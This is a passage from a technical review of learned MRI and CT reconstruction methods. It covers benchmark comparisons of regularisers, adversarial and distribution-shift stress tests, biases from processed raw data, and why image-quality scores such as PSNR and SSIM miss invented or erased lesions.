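Goujon and colleagues (2022) tested the convex ridge regulariser on simulated scans made from fastMRI knee images. The table gives average peak signal-to-noise ratios in decibels for 50 images without fat suppression.

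| Method | Guarantee with undersampled data | 4×, 15 coils | 8×, 15 coils | 4×, one coil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | Minimises a convex objective | 38.06 | 32.77 | 32.44 |
| Plug-and-play, constrained denoiser | Reaches a fixed point | 37.88 | 32.52 | 31.37 |
| Convex ridge regulariser | Minimises a convex objective | 39.54 | 34.29 | 33.99 |
| Plug-and-play, DnCNN | None | 39.55 | 35.11 | 35.24 |

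The convex regulariser clearly beat the other methods with guarantees. It trailed DnCNN by 0.01 dB at 4× with 15 coils, 0.82 dB at 8×, and 1.25 dB with a single coil. Requiring convexity therefore lowers the score most when the measurements constrain the image least. These figures slightly favour the convex method because its best version was trained on MR images. When it was trained on photographs, its best scores were 39.34, 34.02 and 33.63 dB, respectively. In rare cases DnCNN exaggerated details, which average scores don't show.

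Hertrich and colleagues compared more kinds of penalty, and an unrolled network, on simulated chest CT scans taken from 60 directions. They tested on 128 images. Most of the learned penalties in the next table were trained by bilevel optimisation, which adjusts R so that the minimiser is close to the reference image. NETT and the learned proximal network each have their own training method.

| Method | Objective | Score (dB) |
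|---|---|---|
| Total variation | Convex | 30.99 |
| NETT | Non-convex | 32.01 |
| Learned proximal network (plug-and-play) | Non-convex, penalty only implicit | 32.08 |
| Input-convex network | Convex | 32.16 |
| Convex ridge regulariser | Convex | 32.30 |
| Weakly convex ridge regulariser | Non-convex, limited negative curvature | 32.85 |
| U-Net applied to a simple reconstruction | None | 33.03 |
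| Learned primal-dual (unrolled) | None | 33.71 |
| Least-squares residual | Non-convex | 33.72 |

The least-squares residual penalty has the same form as the penalty in a gradient-step denoiser, and here it uses a network of about four million parameters. Reconstruction with this penalty matched the unrolled network, even though it minimises a stated objective with an algorithm proven to reach a stationary point. Using an explicit objective therefore did not reduce accuracy in this test, but requiring that objective to be convex reduced it by 1.4 dB. Without convexity, there is no guarantee that every starting image leads to an equally good minimum.

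The training method also affected the results. With adversarial training, the weakly convex ridge regulariser reached 32.48 dB, while a much larger network, total deep variation, reached only 32.33 dB. Bilevel training raised the larger network's score to 33.67 dB.

### Blurred and invented detail

More flexible penalties can also produce more convincing errors. When Hertrich and colleagues denoised a photograph of a castle, the two most accurate penalties produced attractive windows that differed significantly from the real ones. Denoising has no null space, so noise alone was enough to allow these errors. Hertrich and colleagues write that networks trained end to end may add structures that resemble the training data, and that their largest penalties do this much less. They report detecting no such artefacts with the smaller penalties.

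Denker, Hertrich and Neumayer (2026), in *A Stability Benchmark of Generative Regularizers for Inverse Problems*, compared learned penalties with methods based on generative models, using CT scans of walnuts. With only 16 viewing directions, the least-squares residual penalty scored 29.60 dB and the diffusion method DiffPIR scored 27.71 dB. DiffPIR's images fitted the measurements to within the noise but contained invented structures. In general, the learned penalties blurred details they could not determine, while the diffusion methods replaced them with realistic ones. Denker and colleagues consider blur less harmful in medicine because someone reading the scan can recognise it as a failure.

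Denker and colleagues also lowered the noise towards zero in scans from 128 directions, where a convergent regularisation should approach the true image. Total variation and both learned penalties in the test did so. PnP-Flow was the only generative method that fully passed, and diffusion posterior sampling did not improve. When the training images showed human organs, ellipses or faces instead of walnuts, the weakly convex ridge regulariser was the only learned method that always scored above total variation. It has about 10,000 parameters, compared with 80 million in the diffusion models, and Denker and colleagues suspect that its small size is the reason. Walnut scans do not reproduce any clinical application, so the results are better evidence of how these methods can fail than of how often they would fail in patients.

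Herfeld and colleagues see the same restraint as a limitation and conclude that gradient-step methods are unsuitable for severely underdetermined problems because they cannot hallucinate the missing content. That may be a defect in photo editing, but it is an advantage in a knee scan as long as viewers can see that content is missing.

### A perfect minimiser and a false image

A penalty can satisfy every condition in the convex theory and still produce sharp, false detail. Let R be the squared distance to the average training image m,

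R(x) = ‖x − m‖², with m = (5, 1, 1, 1)

and let the single-coil four-pixel scan give the data (8, 4). The image m fits these data exactly, so the data term is zero at m, and so is the penalty. The objective is strongly convex and cannot be negative, so m is its only minimiser, for every positive λ. If the patient is (3, 1, 3, 1), the reconstruction is wrong by 2.83, and the third pixel has lost two thirds of its brightness.

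No convergence test would reveal the error, because the algorithm reaches m from every starting image. It would move away even from the patient's true image, where the objective is 8λ, compared with zero at m. Noise has little effect, since a change in the measurements moves the reconstruction by less than half as much. The method is also a convergent regularisation, because m has the lowest penalty among the images that fit the data.

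The reconstruction still depends on the scan, unlike the output of a network that always returns the same knee. For a patient twice as bright, (6, 2, 6, 2), the data are (16, 8), and with a very small λ the reconstruction is about (8, 2, 4, 2), which matches both measured totals. But the training set determines whatever the scan doesn't measure, so the difference between the first and third pixels is 4, as it is in m, and will be 4 for every patient.

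### Is a certified computation worth having?

Supporters of guaranteed methods can accept this example and still argue that its error is easier to deal with, because it is reproducible. The same data give the same image whatever the starting point, and there is a known limit on how much noise can change that image. An investigator can also trace the error by evaluating both terms of the objective with and without the disputed detail. Here the data term is zero for both images, while the penalty R is 0 for the false image and 8 for the true one, so the detail came from R and not from the scanner. The data term can be checked this way for any reconstruction method, but an unrolled network has no penalty to evaluate.

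Critics answer that the theorem guarantees how the computation behaves, not that the image matches the anatomy. Attribution helps only once someone suspects an error, and a sharp, plausible image gives no reason to. Reproducibility can even mislead, because if a radiologist doubts a finding and repeats the scan with the same protocol, the same penalty will produce the same false detail, which then looks like confirmation. Convexity also doesn't ensure that errors appear as blur. The penalties in the CT tests tended to blur because they were built from local filters or trained to produce cautious reconstructions, but ‖x − m‖² is strongly convex and produces sharp false detail.

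The critics are right about what the theorems cover. But the supporters' case is stronger than it was when guarantees always meant poorer images, because the CT comparison found no loss of image quality from using an explicit objective. A guarantee rules out the algorithm as a source of error, but the penalty and the assumed physics still need to be tested on patients who differ from the training set.

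### What a reviewer should ask to see

A reviewer needs the formula for the penalty R, its training images and training objective, and whether it is strongly convex, convex, weakly convex or none of these. The most informative addition is a list of R's values for pairs of images that differ only by a lesion. If adding a small tear raises R sharply, the software will show a tear only when the measured data strongly support it.

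The strength of the penalty's effect depends on λ. With the overlapping coils, the data of (3, 1, 3, 1) and (5, 1, 1, 1) differ by 0.28. Suppose the penalty is again ‖x − m‖², the patient's true image is (3, 1, 3, 1) and there is no noise. The false image, (5, 1, 1, 1), then has a data term of 0.04 and a penalty of zero, while the true image has a data term of zero and a penalty of 8λ. The true image has the lower objective only if λ is below 0.005. A reviewer should therefore ask how the developer chose λ and whether it changes with the noise level, since the proof of convergent regularisation does not cover a fixed λ. Developers often tune λ for the best average score, which can hide the loss of rare lesions. Comparing reconstructions at half and twice the chosen λ shows which details depend on it.

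Denker and colleagues recommend that every study report data consistency, measured as the squared mismatch between image and scan data divided by the value expected from noise alone. A ratio well above one means that the image contradicts the scan. An image with a low ratio can still contain false structures, as DiffPIR's reconstruction of the walnut did at a ratio of 0.63.

The stopping rule matters because a theorem about the minimiser applies only to software that gets close to it. When Goujon and colleagues tested the adversarial convex regulariser on CT, they followed its developers and ran a fixed 400 gradient steps, which does not show how close the result is to the minimiser. Many programs instead stop when the relative change per iteration falls below a threshold such as 10⁻⁴, the value used for denoising with the weakly convex regulariser. This is reasonable in denoising, where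 the data term constrains every part of the image. In the null space, however, only the penalty acts, and its effect may be very weak, so a small change per iteration may not mean that the result is close to the minimiser.

In the single-coil example with λ = 0.0001 and a step size of 0.2, an algorithm that starts from the zero-filled image (3, 1, 3, 1) changes it by only 0.0025% in the first iteration. The program therefore stops and returns (3, 1, 3, 1), although the minimiser is (5, 1, 1, 1). A better stopping rule for a strongly convex objective uses a bound on the distance to the minimiser. This distance is at most the size of the objective's gradient divided by its smallest curvature, which is 2λ here. At the zero-filled image the bound is 2.83, exactly the remaining distance.

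## Stress-testing with perturbations, unfamiliar scans and realistic raw data

An assessor who cannot inspect a product's penalty or denoiser can still change the software's input and see how the image changes. A stress test might add a small perturbation chosen to do the most harm, use scans unlike the training data, or use raw scanner data instead of easier-to-use research data. Anyone who can run the software can test it with unfamiliar scans or raw data. Finding a harmful perturbation usually requires the network's gradients, so a hospital would have to ask the developer to do it.

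### Searching for the most harmful small change

Genzel, Macdonald and März (2020), in *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks*, write the search as an optimisation problem:

maximise over e:  ‖F(Ax + e) − x‖  subject to  ‖e‖ ≤ η

Here F is the reconstruction method, x is a test image that stands in for the patient, and e is the perturbation of the measurements. The noise budget η limits the total size of e. The search starts from a random e and calculates how the error would respond to a small change in each k-space value. It moves e in the direction that raises the error, shrinks e back to size η if it has grown too large, and repeats. The search can get stuck, so Genzel and colleagues ran it from several random starts and kept the worst result. A large error proves that the method is vulnerable, but the search may still miss the true worst case, so a small error does not prove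 that the method is safe.

The perturbation budget η should reflect the noise in the scanner. For a scan of 16,384 samples, each with noise of level σ, that suggests η = √16,384 σ = 128σ. This is a harsher test than random noise of the same total size, because a worst-case perturbation puts the whole budget into the most harmful pattern, whereas random noise typically contributes only about σ to any one pattern.

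Some researchers instead limit the change in each k-space value to ε, so the total change across m values can reach ε√m. The same limit therefore allows almost four times as much total change in a 15-coil scan as in a single-coil scan.

### Are networks less stable than classical methods?

Much of the debate began when Antun, Renna and colleagues (2020) tested four networks for MRI and two for CT in *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction*. They searched for tiny harmful perturbations, inserted small details such as letters and card symbols, and varied the amount of data. In the table, a dash means the main article gives no result.

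| Network | Data collected in training | Tiny perturbation | Inserted detail | More data than in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUTOMAP (MRI) | 60% of k-space | Severe distortion | Preserved | Not possible |
| Deep MRI | 33% of k-space | Severe artefacts | Preserved | Better image |
| MRI-VN | 15% of k-space, 15 coils | Misleading artefacts | Partly degraded | No improvement |
| DAGAN (MRI) | 20% of k-space | – | Blurred | Worse image |
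| Med 50 (CT) | 50 views | Clear artefacts | – | Worse image |
| Ell 50 (CT) | 50 views | – | Lost | Worse image |

The Deep MRI network reproduced inserted symbols well, although its training images contained none. But a perturbation too small to see produced artefacts that a radiologist could mistake for anatomy. A network that passes one of these tests can therefore fail the other.

The least expected result was that image quality fell when more samples were acquired. This is probably because a network learns to remove the artefacts of one sampling pattern, and extra samples change those artefacts. Antun and colleagues point out that Philips scanners with compressed sensing let the user change the undersampling for every scan, and conclude that developers may need to retrain a network for each pattern.

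Antun and colleagues also reconstructed the perturbed data with compressed sensing and found it unaffected, but they had designed the perturbations to harm the networks. A fair comparison would test each method with a perturbation designed against it.

Genzel and colleagues did this for total variation by running the search through the steps of its iterative solver. They added random noise to the networks' training data. The next table gives average errors on 30 fastMRI knee images, as a percentage of the size of the image. The simulated scans used one coil and 50 radial lines, which collect about 17% of k-space. ItNet is an unrolled network that alternates a U-Net with a step that brings the image closer to the measured data.

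| Method | No perturbation | Worst case found, 1% budget | Worst case found, 2.5% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 8.39 | 10.34 | 12.96 |
| U-Net | 8.18 | 8.67 | 9.84 |
| ItNet | 7.08 | 7.67 | 9.20 |

The networks were at least as robust as total variation here. Genzel and colleagues suspect that training without noise caused the instability in the earlier study. That wouldn't explain AUTOMAP's instability, because Antun and colleagues report that its training data contained white noise. A network similar to AUTOMAP that Genzel and colleagues trained was robust, so the amount of noise or other design details must matter too.

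Their result also depends on the radial sampling. When they used the line-by-line sampling of the original fastMRI challenge, both total variation and a network produced line-shaped artefacts, even though the scan collected more data (23% of k-space). Skipping whole lines brings features in one direction closer to the null space, so a small perturbation can change them a lot. Most clinical scans fill k-space line by line, so this result is more relevant to hospitals.

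In *Measuring Robustness in Deep Learning Based Compressive Sensing*, Darestani, Chaudhari and Heckel (2021) attacked a U-Net, the end-to-end variational network, a wavelet-sparsity method and an untrained network on ten knee images, using line sampling at 4× acceleration with 15 coils. All four methods were vulnerable to perturbations designed against them. A perturbation designed against the wavelet-sparsity method badly damaged that method's reconstruction but only mildly affected the U-Net's, while one designed against the U-Net had the opposite effect. Darestani and colleagues decline to rank the methods because their search might have found the worst perturbation for one method and missed it for another.

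Reconstructing the perturbed data with a second method helps show whether an artefact comes from the data or the network. In a test on synthetic images of ellipses, Genzel and colleagues used total variation to reconstruct data with a perturbation designed against ItNet, and the same false ellipses appeared. The perturbation had added evidence of the ellipses to the data, and both methods responded to it. If an artefact appears only in the network's image, the network is the more likely cause.

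### Drawing a false line into a scan

A radiologist can't tell from a large total error whether software would invent a specific finding. In *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations*, Buğday, Saeys and Peck (2026) therefore searched for a perturbation that adds a short white line to the centre of the image. The search aims to make the reconstruction match an image containing the line within a small region around it, and match the original reconstruction everywhere else. It runs for 150 steps and may change each k-space value by at most 10⁻⁶.

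This limit is in the units of the data files, so it is hard to interpret on its own. The change in the zero-filled image is easier to interpret; it averaged 1 to 2% and was invisible to the eye. Buğday and colleagues applied the attack to publicly available, pretrained versions of the U-Net and the end-to-end variational network. The table compares each network's reconstructions of clean and perturbed multi-coil data. A lower peak signal-to-noise ratio or a higher relative error means that the image changed more.

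| Network and anatomy | Peak signal-to-noise ratio (dB) | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
| U-Net, brain | 26.0 | 0.76 |
| Variational network, brain | 41.7 | 0.10 |
| U-Net, knee | 28.5 | 0.23 |
| Variational network, knee | 31.7 | 0.42 |

The brain results differ by 15.7 dB, so the squared change was about 37 times smaller for the variational network. This suggests the attack disturbed the U-Net's brain images much more widely. The variational network's repeated steps towards the data may have helped, but the experiment did not test that.

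The variational network's higher score could come from a perfectly executed attack. In a 320 × 320 image, a line one pixel wide and 28 pixels long, at half the peak brightness, gives 41.7 dB if nothing else changes. The score also doesn't measure accuracy, because it compares two reconstructions without checking either against the patient. The knee results are further evidence against a general ranking, since the variational network has the better signal-to-noise ratio but the worse relative error.

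Buğday and colleagues report that successful attacks often distorted anatomy far from the line, adding false brain folds and changing the shape of the knee joint. Common image scores did not reliably separate attacked scans from clean ones, because a small false detail barely affects an average over the whole image. They consider the wider dispute over the robustness of networks and classical methods unsettled.

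### Does worst-case noise matter if nobody attacks?

An MRI scanner is a closed system, and nobody has reason to think that attackers are altering k-space data. Buğday and colleagues tested optimised perturbations, not random noise of the same size, so their experiments don't establish their conclusion that such hallucinations can easily arise from noise alone.

On the ellipse images, Genzel and colleagues found that random noise did far less harm than a worst-case perturbation of the same size, for both the U-Net and total variation. The U-Net's error was 2.9% without noise, 3.7% with random noise 8% the size of the data, and 20.4% with the worst-case perturbation. The corresponding errors for total variation were 0.4%, 5.5% and 20.7%.

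Antun and colleagues argue that harmful perturbations need not be rare. They took a perturbation that caused artefacts in Deep MRI, added random noise a quarter of its size, and still saw the artefacts, so the data need not match the harmful pattern exactly. But random noise alone is still extremely unlikely to come close to that pattern. Their stronger argument is that scans also contain non-random errors, from patient movement or faulty equipment. Darestani and colleagues add coil failure, drift of the main magnetic field and poorly adjusted gradients to these sources.

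Such errors can be much larger than the budgets in worst-case searches. If the patient moves by d pixels in an image N pixels wide, line k of k-space is multiplied by

e^(−2πi kd/N)

If the image is 320 pixels across in the direction of movement, a one-pixel shift leaves the central k-space line unchanged, but changes line 10 from the centre by about 20% of its magnitude and line 80 by 141%. Such motion has few free parameters, so an assessor can simulate it by taking a clean scan, multiplying every line acquired after a chosen moment by the phase factor for the shift, and trying a range of moments and distances. To simulate a failed coil, the assessor sets that coil's data to zero. Neither test requires the network's gradients.

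Motion degrades images from any reconstruction method, so testers should also reconstruct the same corrupted data with a conventional method. Ghosting or blur is expected in both images. If the network's image shows a sharp structure that is absent from the conventional image and from the patient's anatomy in both positions, that is a reason to reject the software for that protocol.

The worst-case search is still useful for comparing two versions of a product or finding the kind of detail it is most likely to invent. Developers can also aim the search at the anatomy of interest. According to Buğday and colleagues, Morshuis and colleagues did this in 2022 by maximising the error inside a chosen region of fastMRI images. Tests with plausible motion and hardware faults are more informative for estimating the risk to patients, because a hospital will encounter both.

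### Scans unlike the training data

A hospital will also scan patients and use settings that the training set did not include. To measure the effect of such a distribution shift, the assessor keeps the network fixed, changes one property of the scans, and compares its score on the new scans with that of the same design trained on scans of that kind. Comparing only the network's old and new scores can mislead, because some scans are harder for every method. For example, if a network trained on knees scores 0.90 on knees and 0.85 on brains, and the same design trained on brains scores 0.92 on brains, the shift lowered the brain score by 0.07, although the network's own score fell by only 0.05.

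Darestani and colleagues tested methods developed on fastMRI knees with 18 knee volumes from Stanford. The anatomy was the same, but the slices were 0.6 mm thick instead of 3 mm, and the scanner had acquired each knee as a single volume. They also tested methods developed on knees with brain scans, and vice versa. In a third test, they used the 100 images out of 995 that another network had reconstructed worst. Structural similarity fell in every test, by a similar amount for trained networks, an untrained network and wavelet sparsity. The method that was best on familiar scans usually remained best.

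Wavelet-sparsity reconstructions can lose quality on a new anatomy because the best penalty weight λ for knees may be wrong for brains. Retuning λ takes little data. Darestani and Heckel (2020), in *Accelerated MRI with Un-trained Neural Networks*, needed only ten images of each anatomy to tune their untrained networks. Adapting a trained network may take far more data, so methods that lose the same amount of image quality are not necessarily equally easy to fix.

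The methods also failed in different ways despite their similar averages. After training on knees, the U-Net and the variational network left fold-over in some brain images. The variational network was also especially sensitive to the resolution of the Stanford data, which Darestani and colleagues had to adjust by hand before the comparison. A routine protocol change could have the same effect if the software does not check its input.

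Lin and Heckel (2023), in *Robustness of Deep Learning for Accelerated MRI*, studied how much the choice of training data can reduce these losses. At 4× acceleration, they tested shifts from knees to brains, from other brain contrasts to T2-weighted images, and from 1.5-tesla to 3-tesla scanners. In all three cases, training on a varied set worked better on the unfamiliar scans than training on the single most suitable subset. A network trained on two kinds of scan also did as well on each as a network trained on that kind alone.

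They then trained networks on 13 datasets with 413,000 slices, from scanners with field strengths between 0.3 and 7 tesla. These networks clearly outperformed networks trained only on fastMRI on four other datasets, and did equally well on fastMRI. For one set of brain images in an unfamiliar orientation, the variational network almost matched one trained on that set, but in many other cases a gap remained between networks trained on the diverse data and those trained on the target data.

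Long training can make a network worse at reconstructing unfamiliar scans. When Lin and Heckel trained a U-Net on T2-weighted brain images, its scores on knees rose until about the 15th pass through the training data and then fell, while its scores on brains kept rising slightly. They call this distributional overfitting. A developer who selects the version with the best score on familiar scans may therefore choose a less robust one. An assessor should ask which scans the developer used to decide when to stop training.

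For patients, the most important shift is disease that was absent from the training data. Lin and Heckel compared networks trained on 4,500 brain images without abnormalities with networks trained on those images plus 2,500 with abnormalities. Within the abnormal regions, both groups' reconstructions had essentially the same structural similarity, even when the abnormality covered no more than 1% of the image. This encouraging result suggests that the measurements largely determined how these lesions appeared at 4× acceleration with several coils. But average similarity doesn't show whether a radiologist would miss an individual lesion, and the result may not hold at higher acceleration, where the data determine less of the image.

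Darestani and colleagues measured errors in the abnormal regions of 22 annotated knee images. The variational network had the lowest error, followed by the U-Net, the untrained network and wavelet sparsity. They also cite an image from the 2019 fastMRI challenge in which every competing network failed to show a meniscal tear, so a method that performs best on average can still miss a lesion that needs surgery.

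### Raw data that somebody has already processed

Because raw k-space data are scarce, researchers sometimes apply a Fourier transform to finished images and treat the result as raw data. Heckel, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning for accelerated and robust MRI reconstruction*, call this "off-label" use because the datasets' creators intended them for other tasks, such as outlining organs.

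*Implicit data crimes* (Shimron, Tamir and colleagues, 2022) showed how this practice inflates results. Many scanners enlarge an image by surrounding the measured k-space data with zeros before the inverse Fourier transform. They then combine the coil images with the square root of the sum of squares, which discards the phase. A Fourier transform of the finished image gives a larger k-space that looks fully sampled because it has values everywhere, but the scanner measured only the centre and the outer values came from the processing.

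Undersampling patterns often sample the centre of k-space more densely than the edges. Suppose the padding has enlarged a grid of 256 × 256 samples to 512 × 512, and a researcher keeps 17% of the enlarged grid, for an apparent acceleration of 6×. Shimron and colleagues found that a pattern strongly concentrated at the centre keeps 38% of the genuine samples, so the true acceleration is only 2.6×. With a less concentrated pattern, it is 4.1×.

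To measure the bias, they processed raw fastMRI knee data in controlled ways, then trained and tested each method on each version. Doubling the grid reduced the measured error of compressed sensing by 26 to 34%, that of a dictionary-learning method by 37 to 42%, and that of MoDL, the unrolled network, by 38 to 41%, although none of the methods had improved. Because the error fell for every method, a comparison with compressed sensing on the same data would not have revealed the problem.

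JPEG compression has a similar effect, because it discards fine detail and leaves a simpler image to reconstruct. In one example, the default compression setting lowered MoDL's error by 30%, although the reconstructions looked alike. The reference image had lost the same detail, so its absence from the reconstruction did not count as error. At 4× acceleration and the strongest compression tested, the average error was 36% lower.

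A network trained on images whose grid had been doubled by padding performed 47% worse on real data without padding than on padded data. Knee images reconstructed from the unpadded data were blurred around the meniscus, and some details were barely visible.

These figures may understate the total bias, because Shimron and colleagues used single-coil data without phase even in their unpadded baseline. An image without phase has a symmetric k-space, so about half of the k-space samples determine the rest. Genzel and colleagues also simulated their radial knee scans from finished images without phase. The missing phase affects networks and total variation alike, so it distorts the comparison between them less than it distorts the error values.

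A test on real raw data can still be too easy. Undersampling is usually simulated by discarding measurements from a full scan, and the reference image comes from that same scan, so the image and the undersampled data contain the same noise. For single-coil data, the remaining measurements match the reference exactly, as if the scanner had added no noise. Genzel and colleagues call this an inverse crime and recommend adding noise to the measurements. A more realistic test would acquire the undersampled data in a separate, faster scan, although the patient may move between scans.

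An assessor should ask for the full history of the test data, from the scanner to the file. Shimron and colleagues recommend checking the edges of k-space for padding and cropping out any that is found. The developer should also report the acceleration relative to the samples the scanner measured.

### Remedies and their cost in accuracy

Adding random noise to the training data is the simplest defence against small perturbations. Genzel and colleagues drew new noise for every pass through the data and varied its strength. In a test with handwritten digits, ItNet's error rose sharply when worst-case perturbations reached about 15% if the network had been trained without noise, but not if it had been trained with noise.

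Making a network more robust can also make it lose detail, as Gottschling and colleagues also found. In *Can stable and accurate neural networks be computed?*, Colbrook, Antun and Hansen (2021) trained two U-Nets on images of ellipses, one with noisy measurements and one with noiseless measurements. The network trained with noise withstood worst-case perturbations, but it almost entirely removed a small detail of a kind absent from the training images. Giving a hospital a stable network's average error would not reveal this loss, so robustness tests should always include inserted details too.

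Adversarial training goes further by using the worst-case search during training:

minimise over F:  Σᵢ max over ‖e‖ ≤ η of ‖F(yᵢ + e) − xᵢ‖²

For each training image xᵢ with measurements yᵢ, the inner search finds the most harmful perturbation, and training then adjusts the network to reduce the resulting error. This can make reconstructions of unperturbed data less accurate, as the four-pixel scan with overlapping coils shows. The data of (3, 1, 3, 1) and (5, 1, 1, 1) differ by 0.28. If these are the only training images and the budget is slightly above 0.28, a perturbation can turn either patient's data into the other's. The network that minimizes the objective then returns the midpoint, (4, 1, 2, 1), for both, even when the scan has no noise.

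The budget therefore determines how much contrast the developer gives up for stability, in line with the trade-off that Gottschling and colleagues proved. A budget far above the scanner's noise loses detail that the measurements could have supported. An assessor should ask for the budget in units of that noise, and for images of faint lesions reconstructed before and after adversarial training.

Colbrook and colleagues propose an alternative with a proven error bound, called fast iterative restarted networks (FIRENETs). These networks unroll an algorithm for wavelet sparsity and restart it at intervals to speed up convergence. An algorithm calculates the weights from the forward operator and the assumed sparsity, without training on example images. The error is at most a constant times the noise, plus a term that grows with the image's distance from the sparse model, plus a remainder that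 shrinks exponentially with the number of layers.

This guarantee requires a form of the robust null space property. For MRI, Colbrook and colleagues prove that the property holds with high probability if the scanner samples k-space positions at random according to a specified scheme. A standard protocol with evenly spaced lines does not follow that scheme, so a vendor could not simply cite the theorem for it.

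In an attack on the same scan on which AUTOMAP had failed, the FIRENET's error stayed at roughly the size of the perturbation. The FIRENET could also correct AUTOMAP's distorted image when given it as a starting point. But that scan collected 60% of k-space, an acceleration of only 1.7×. At 4×, wavelet sparsity reproduced the lesions in the 22 annotated knee images less accurately than the three other methods that Darestani and colleagues tested. FIRENETs rely on the same kind of assumption, so at clinical accelerations their stability could come with a fainter image of a tear.

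## Scoring images and finding invented or missing detail

Developers usually report scores averaged over the whole image, so finding a small invented or missing detail requires a tool that works on one region at a time.

### What the common scores measure

The common scores compare a reconstruction x̂ with a reference image x. *CMRxRecon* (2023), which presents a public dataset of heart scans, defines two of them as

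NMSE = ‖x̂ − x‖² / ‖x‖²

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(max(x)² / MSE)

NMSE is the normalised mean squared error and PSNR is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, in decibels. MSE is ‖x̂ − x‖² divided by the number of pixels, and max(x) is the brightest value in the reference. If the brightest value is 1 and the typical error per pixel is 0.025, the MSE is 0.000625 and the PSNR is 32 dB.

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the images in small windows. Its value in one window is

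SSIM = (2μμ̂ + c₁)(2s + c₂) / [(μ² + μ̂² + c₁)(σ² + σ̂² + c₂)]

Here μ and μ̂ are the mean brightness of the window in the reference and in the reconstruction, σ² and σ̂² are the variances, s is the covariance, and c₁ and c₂ are small constants that keep the division stable. The score for the whole image is the mean over all windows. *Hardware Acceleration in Portable MRIs* (2025) calls an SSIM above 0.9 excellent and says that a score below 0.8 indicates visible structural loss. It describes SSIM as especially relevant to diagnosis because changes to anatomical structure lower the score. But a change lowers the score only in the windows where it occurs, so a change to a small lesion, which touches few windows, has little effect on the mean.

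### Why a missing lesion barely registers

A lesion of 10 × 10 pixels covers 100 of the 102,400 pixels in a 320 × 320 image, or about 0.1%. Suppose the lesion is brighter than its surroundings by a tenth of the peak value, and the software erases it. If this error simply adds to the existing one, the MSE rises from 0.000625 to 0.000635 and the PSNR falls by 0.07 dB. A rise of less than 1% in the noise across the image would have the same effect. In general, erasing a detail with contrast c that covers a fraction f of the image lowers the PSNR by

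10 log₁₀(1 + f c² / MSE)

In three dimensions the fraction can be even smaller. Mai, Pham and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Learning-Based Brain MRI Reconstruction* that erasing a 100 mm³ lacunar infarct, a small deep stroke roughly 5 mm across, changes a brain scan's PSNR by about 0.03 dB.

Averaging SSIM over the image also obscures the loss. With windows of 7 × 7 pixels, 256 of the 98,596 window positions overlap the lesion. Even if SSIM fell from 1 to 0 in all of them, the average would fall by only 0.0026.

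Measuring the error only inside the lesion solves this problem. In the same example, the PSNR of those 100 pixels falls from 32 to 19.7 dB. Iagaru and colleagues use scores restricted to a chosen region. Such scores work well for lesions that someone has already marked, but they miss detail that a network invents elsewhere.

Squaring the error also removes its sign. In the four-pixel scan, the squared error is 8 if the software turns (3, 1, 3, 1) into (5, 1, 1, 1), which removes the bright third pixel, and it is also 8 if the software does the reverse, which adds that pixel.

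By contrast, a blur that changes one pixel in ten by 0.05 adds about 26 times as much squared error as erasing the lesion, although a radiologist can see blur and allow for it. *HalluGen* (2025) reports this pattern in images from diffusion models, including brain tumour scans. Images with false content scored better than correct but slightly blurred ones on PSNR and SSIM, and also on LPIPS, which compares features that a trained network extracts. *Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates* (2026) adds that neither FID, which compares whole collections of images, nor the mismatch with the measurements directly tests whether visible details are true.

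Flaws in the reference image also affect all of these comparisons. *Towards Modality- and Sampling-Universal Learning Strategies for Accelerating Cardiovascular Imaging* (2025) reports that in a 2024 heart imaging challenge, SSIM fell as radiologists rated the reconstructions above the reference itself. A network that improves on the reference by removing its noise can score lower as a result.

### The 2020 fastMRI challenge

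The 2020 fastMRI challenge compared SSIM with radiologists' judgements of the same images. The systems are now six years old, but the errors in the leading entries are still a useful test of SSIM. *Results of the 2020 fastMRI Challenge for Machine Learning MR Image Reconstruction* (Muckley, Riemenschneider and colleagues, 2020) reports that the organisers gave entrants 6,405 brain scans for development and withheld the full data of another 894 for evaluation. Two tracks used Siemens scans at 4× and 8× acceleration. A third, the Transfer track, used GE and Philips scans at 4×, although entrants could train only on Siemens data. Eight groups made 19 submissions.

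SSIM determined the three finalists in each track. A neuroradiologist then chose six cases per track, favouring subtle disease at 4× and more obvious disease at 8×. Six radiologists from several hospitals ranked the finalists' images from 1 (best) to 3 by how well they showed the disease, using the fully sampled image as a reference. They did not know which team had made which image. The Philips scans came from volunteers, so small age-related changes took the place of disease.

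| Track | Team | Mean SSIM | Mean rank from radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4× | AIRS Medical | 0.964 | 1.36 |
| 4× | ATB | 0.960 | 2.22 |
| 4× | Neurospin | 0.959 | 1.94 |
| 8× | AIRS Medical | 0.952 | 1.28 |
| 8× | ATB | 0.944 | 2.28 |
| 8× | Neurospin | 0.942 | 2.25 |
| Transfer, 4× | AIRS Medical | 0.940 | 1.11 |
| Transfer, 4× | MRRecon | 0.930 | 1.97 |
| Transfer, 4× | ResoNNance | 0.913 | 2.78 |

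In 16 of the 18 cases, radiologists gave the best rank to the image with the highest SSIM. This is weaker evidence for SSIM than it seems, because one team, AIRS Medical, led every track on both measures. When two entries had similar scores, SSIM did not predict the radiologists' preference. In both Siemens tracks, they ranked Neurospin slightly ahead of ATB, although ATB had the higher SSIM.

The radiologists also often disagreed. Muckley and colleagues measured their agreement with Kendall's coefficient of concordance, which is 1 if all the rankings are identical. It was 0.457 at 4×, 0.386 at 8× and 0.781 in the Transfer track, where the entries differed most. Random rankings by six people would give about 0.17 on average. At 4×, some radiologists saw no important difference in how the finalists showed the disease, so some of the disagreement may be due to the images being equally good.

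Some of the finalists' images contained false anatomy. At 4×, Neurospin's network drew a nonexistent blood vessel, possibly because surgical staples had distorted the magnetic field nearby. At 8×, ATB's network added a bright line that looked like a cleft filled with cerebrospinal fluid, and blurred the edge of a tumour. ResoNNance's network produced either a false sulcus (a groove in the brain's surface) or a false vessel. In other images, networks made an abnormality look more like a normal sulcus or vessel. Muckley and colleagues note that these images had high SSIM scores. Several radiologists said that none of the images they saw at 8× or in the Transfer track would be acceptable in practice.

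By contrast, a harmless choice could lower the score a lot. One team submitted images with an almost black background where the reference images had noise. This lowered its SSIM by about 0.3, more than 100 times the largest loss in the erased-lesion example.

Every finalist had also trained its network to maximise SSIM or a close variant, in some cases combined with a second measure of error. A high SSIM therefore partly shows that the training worked, and is weaker evidence of image quality than a score the developers had not optimised.

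### How often researchers check the scores against readers

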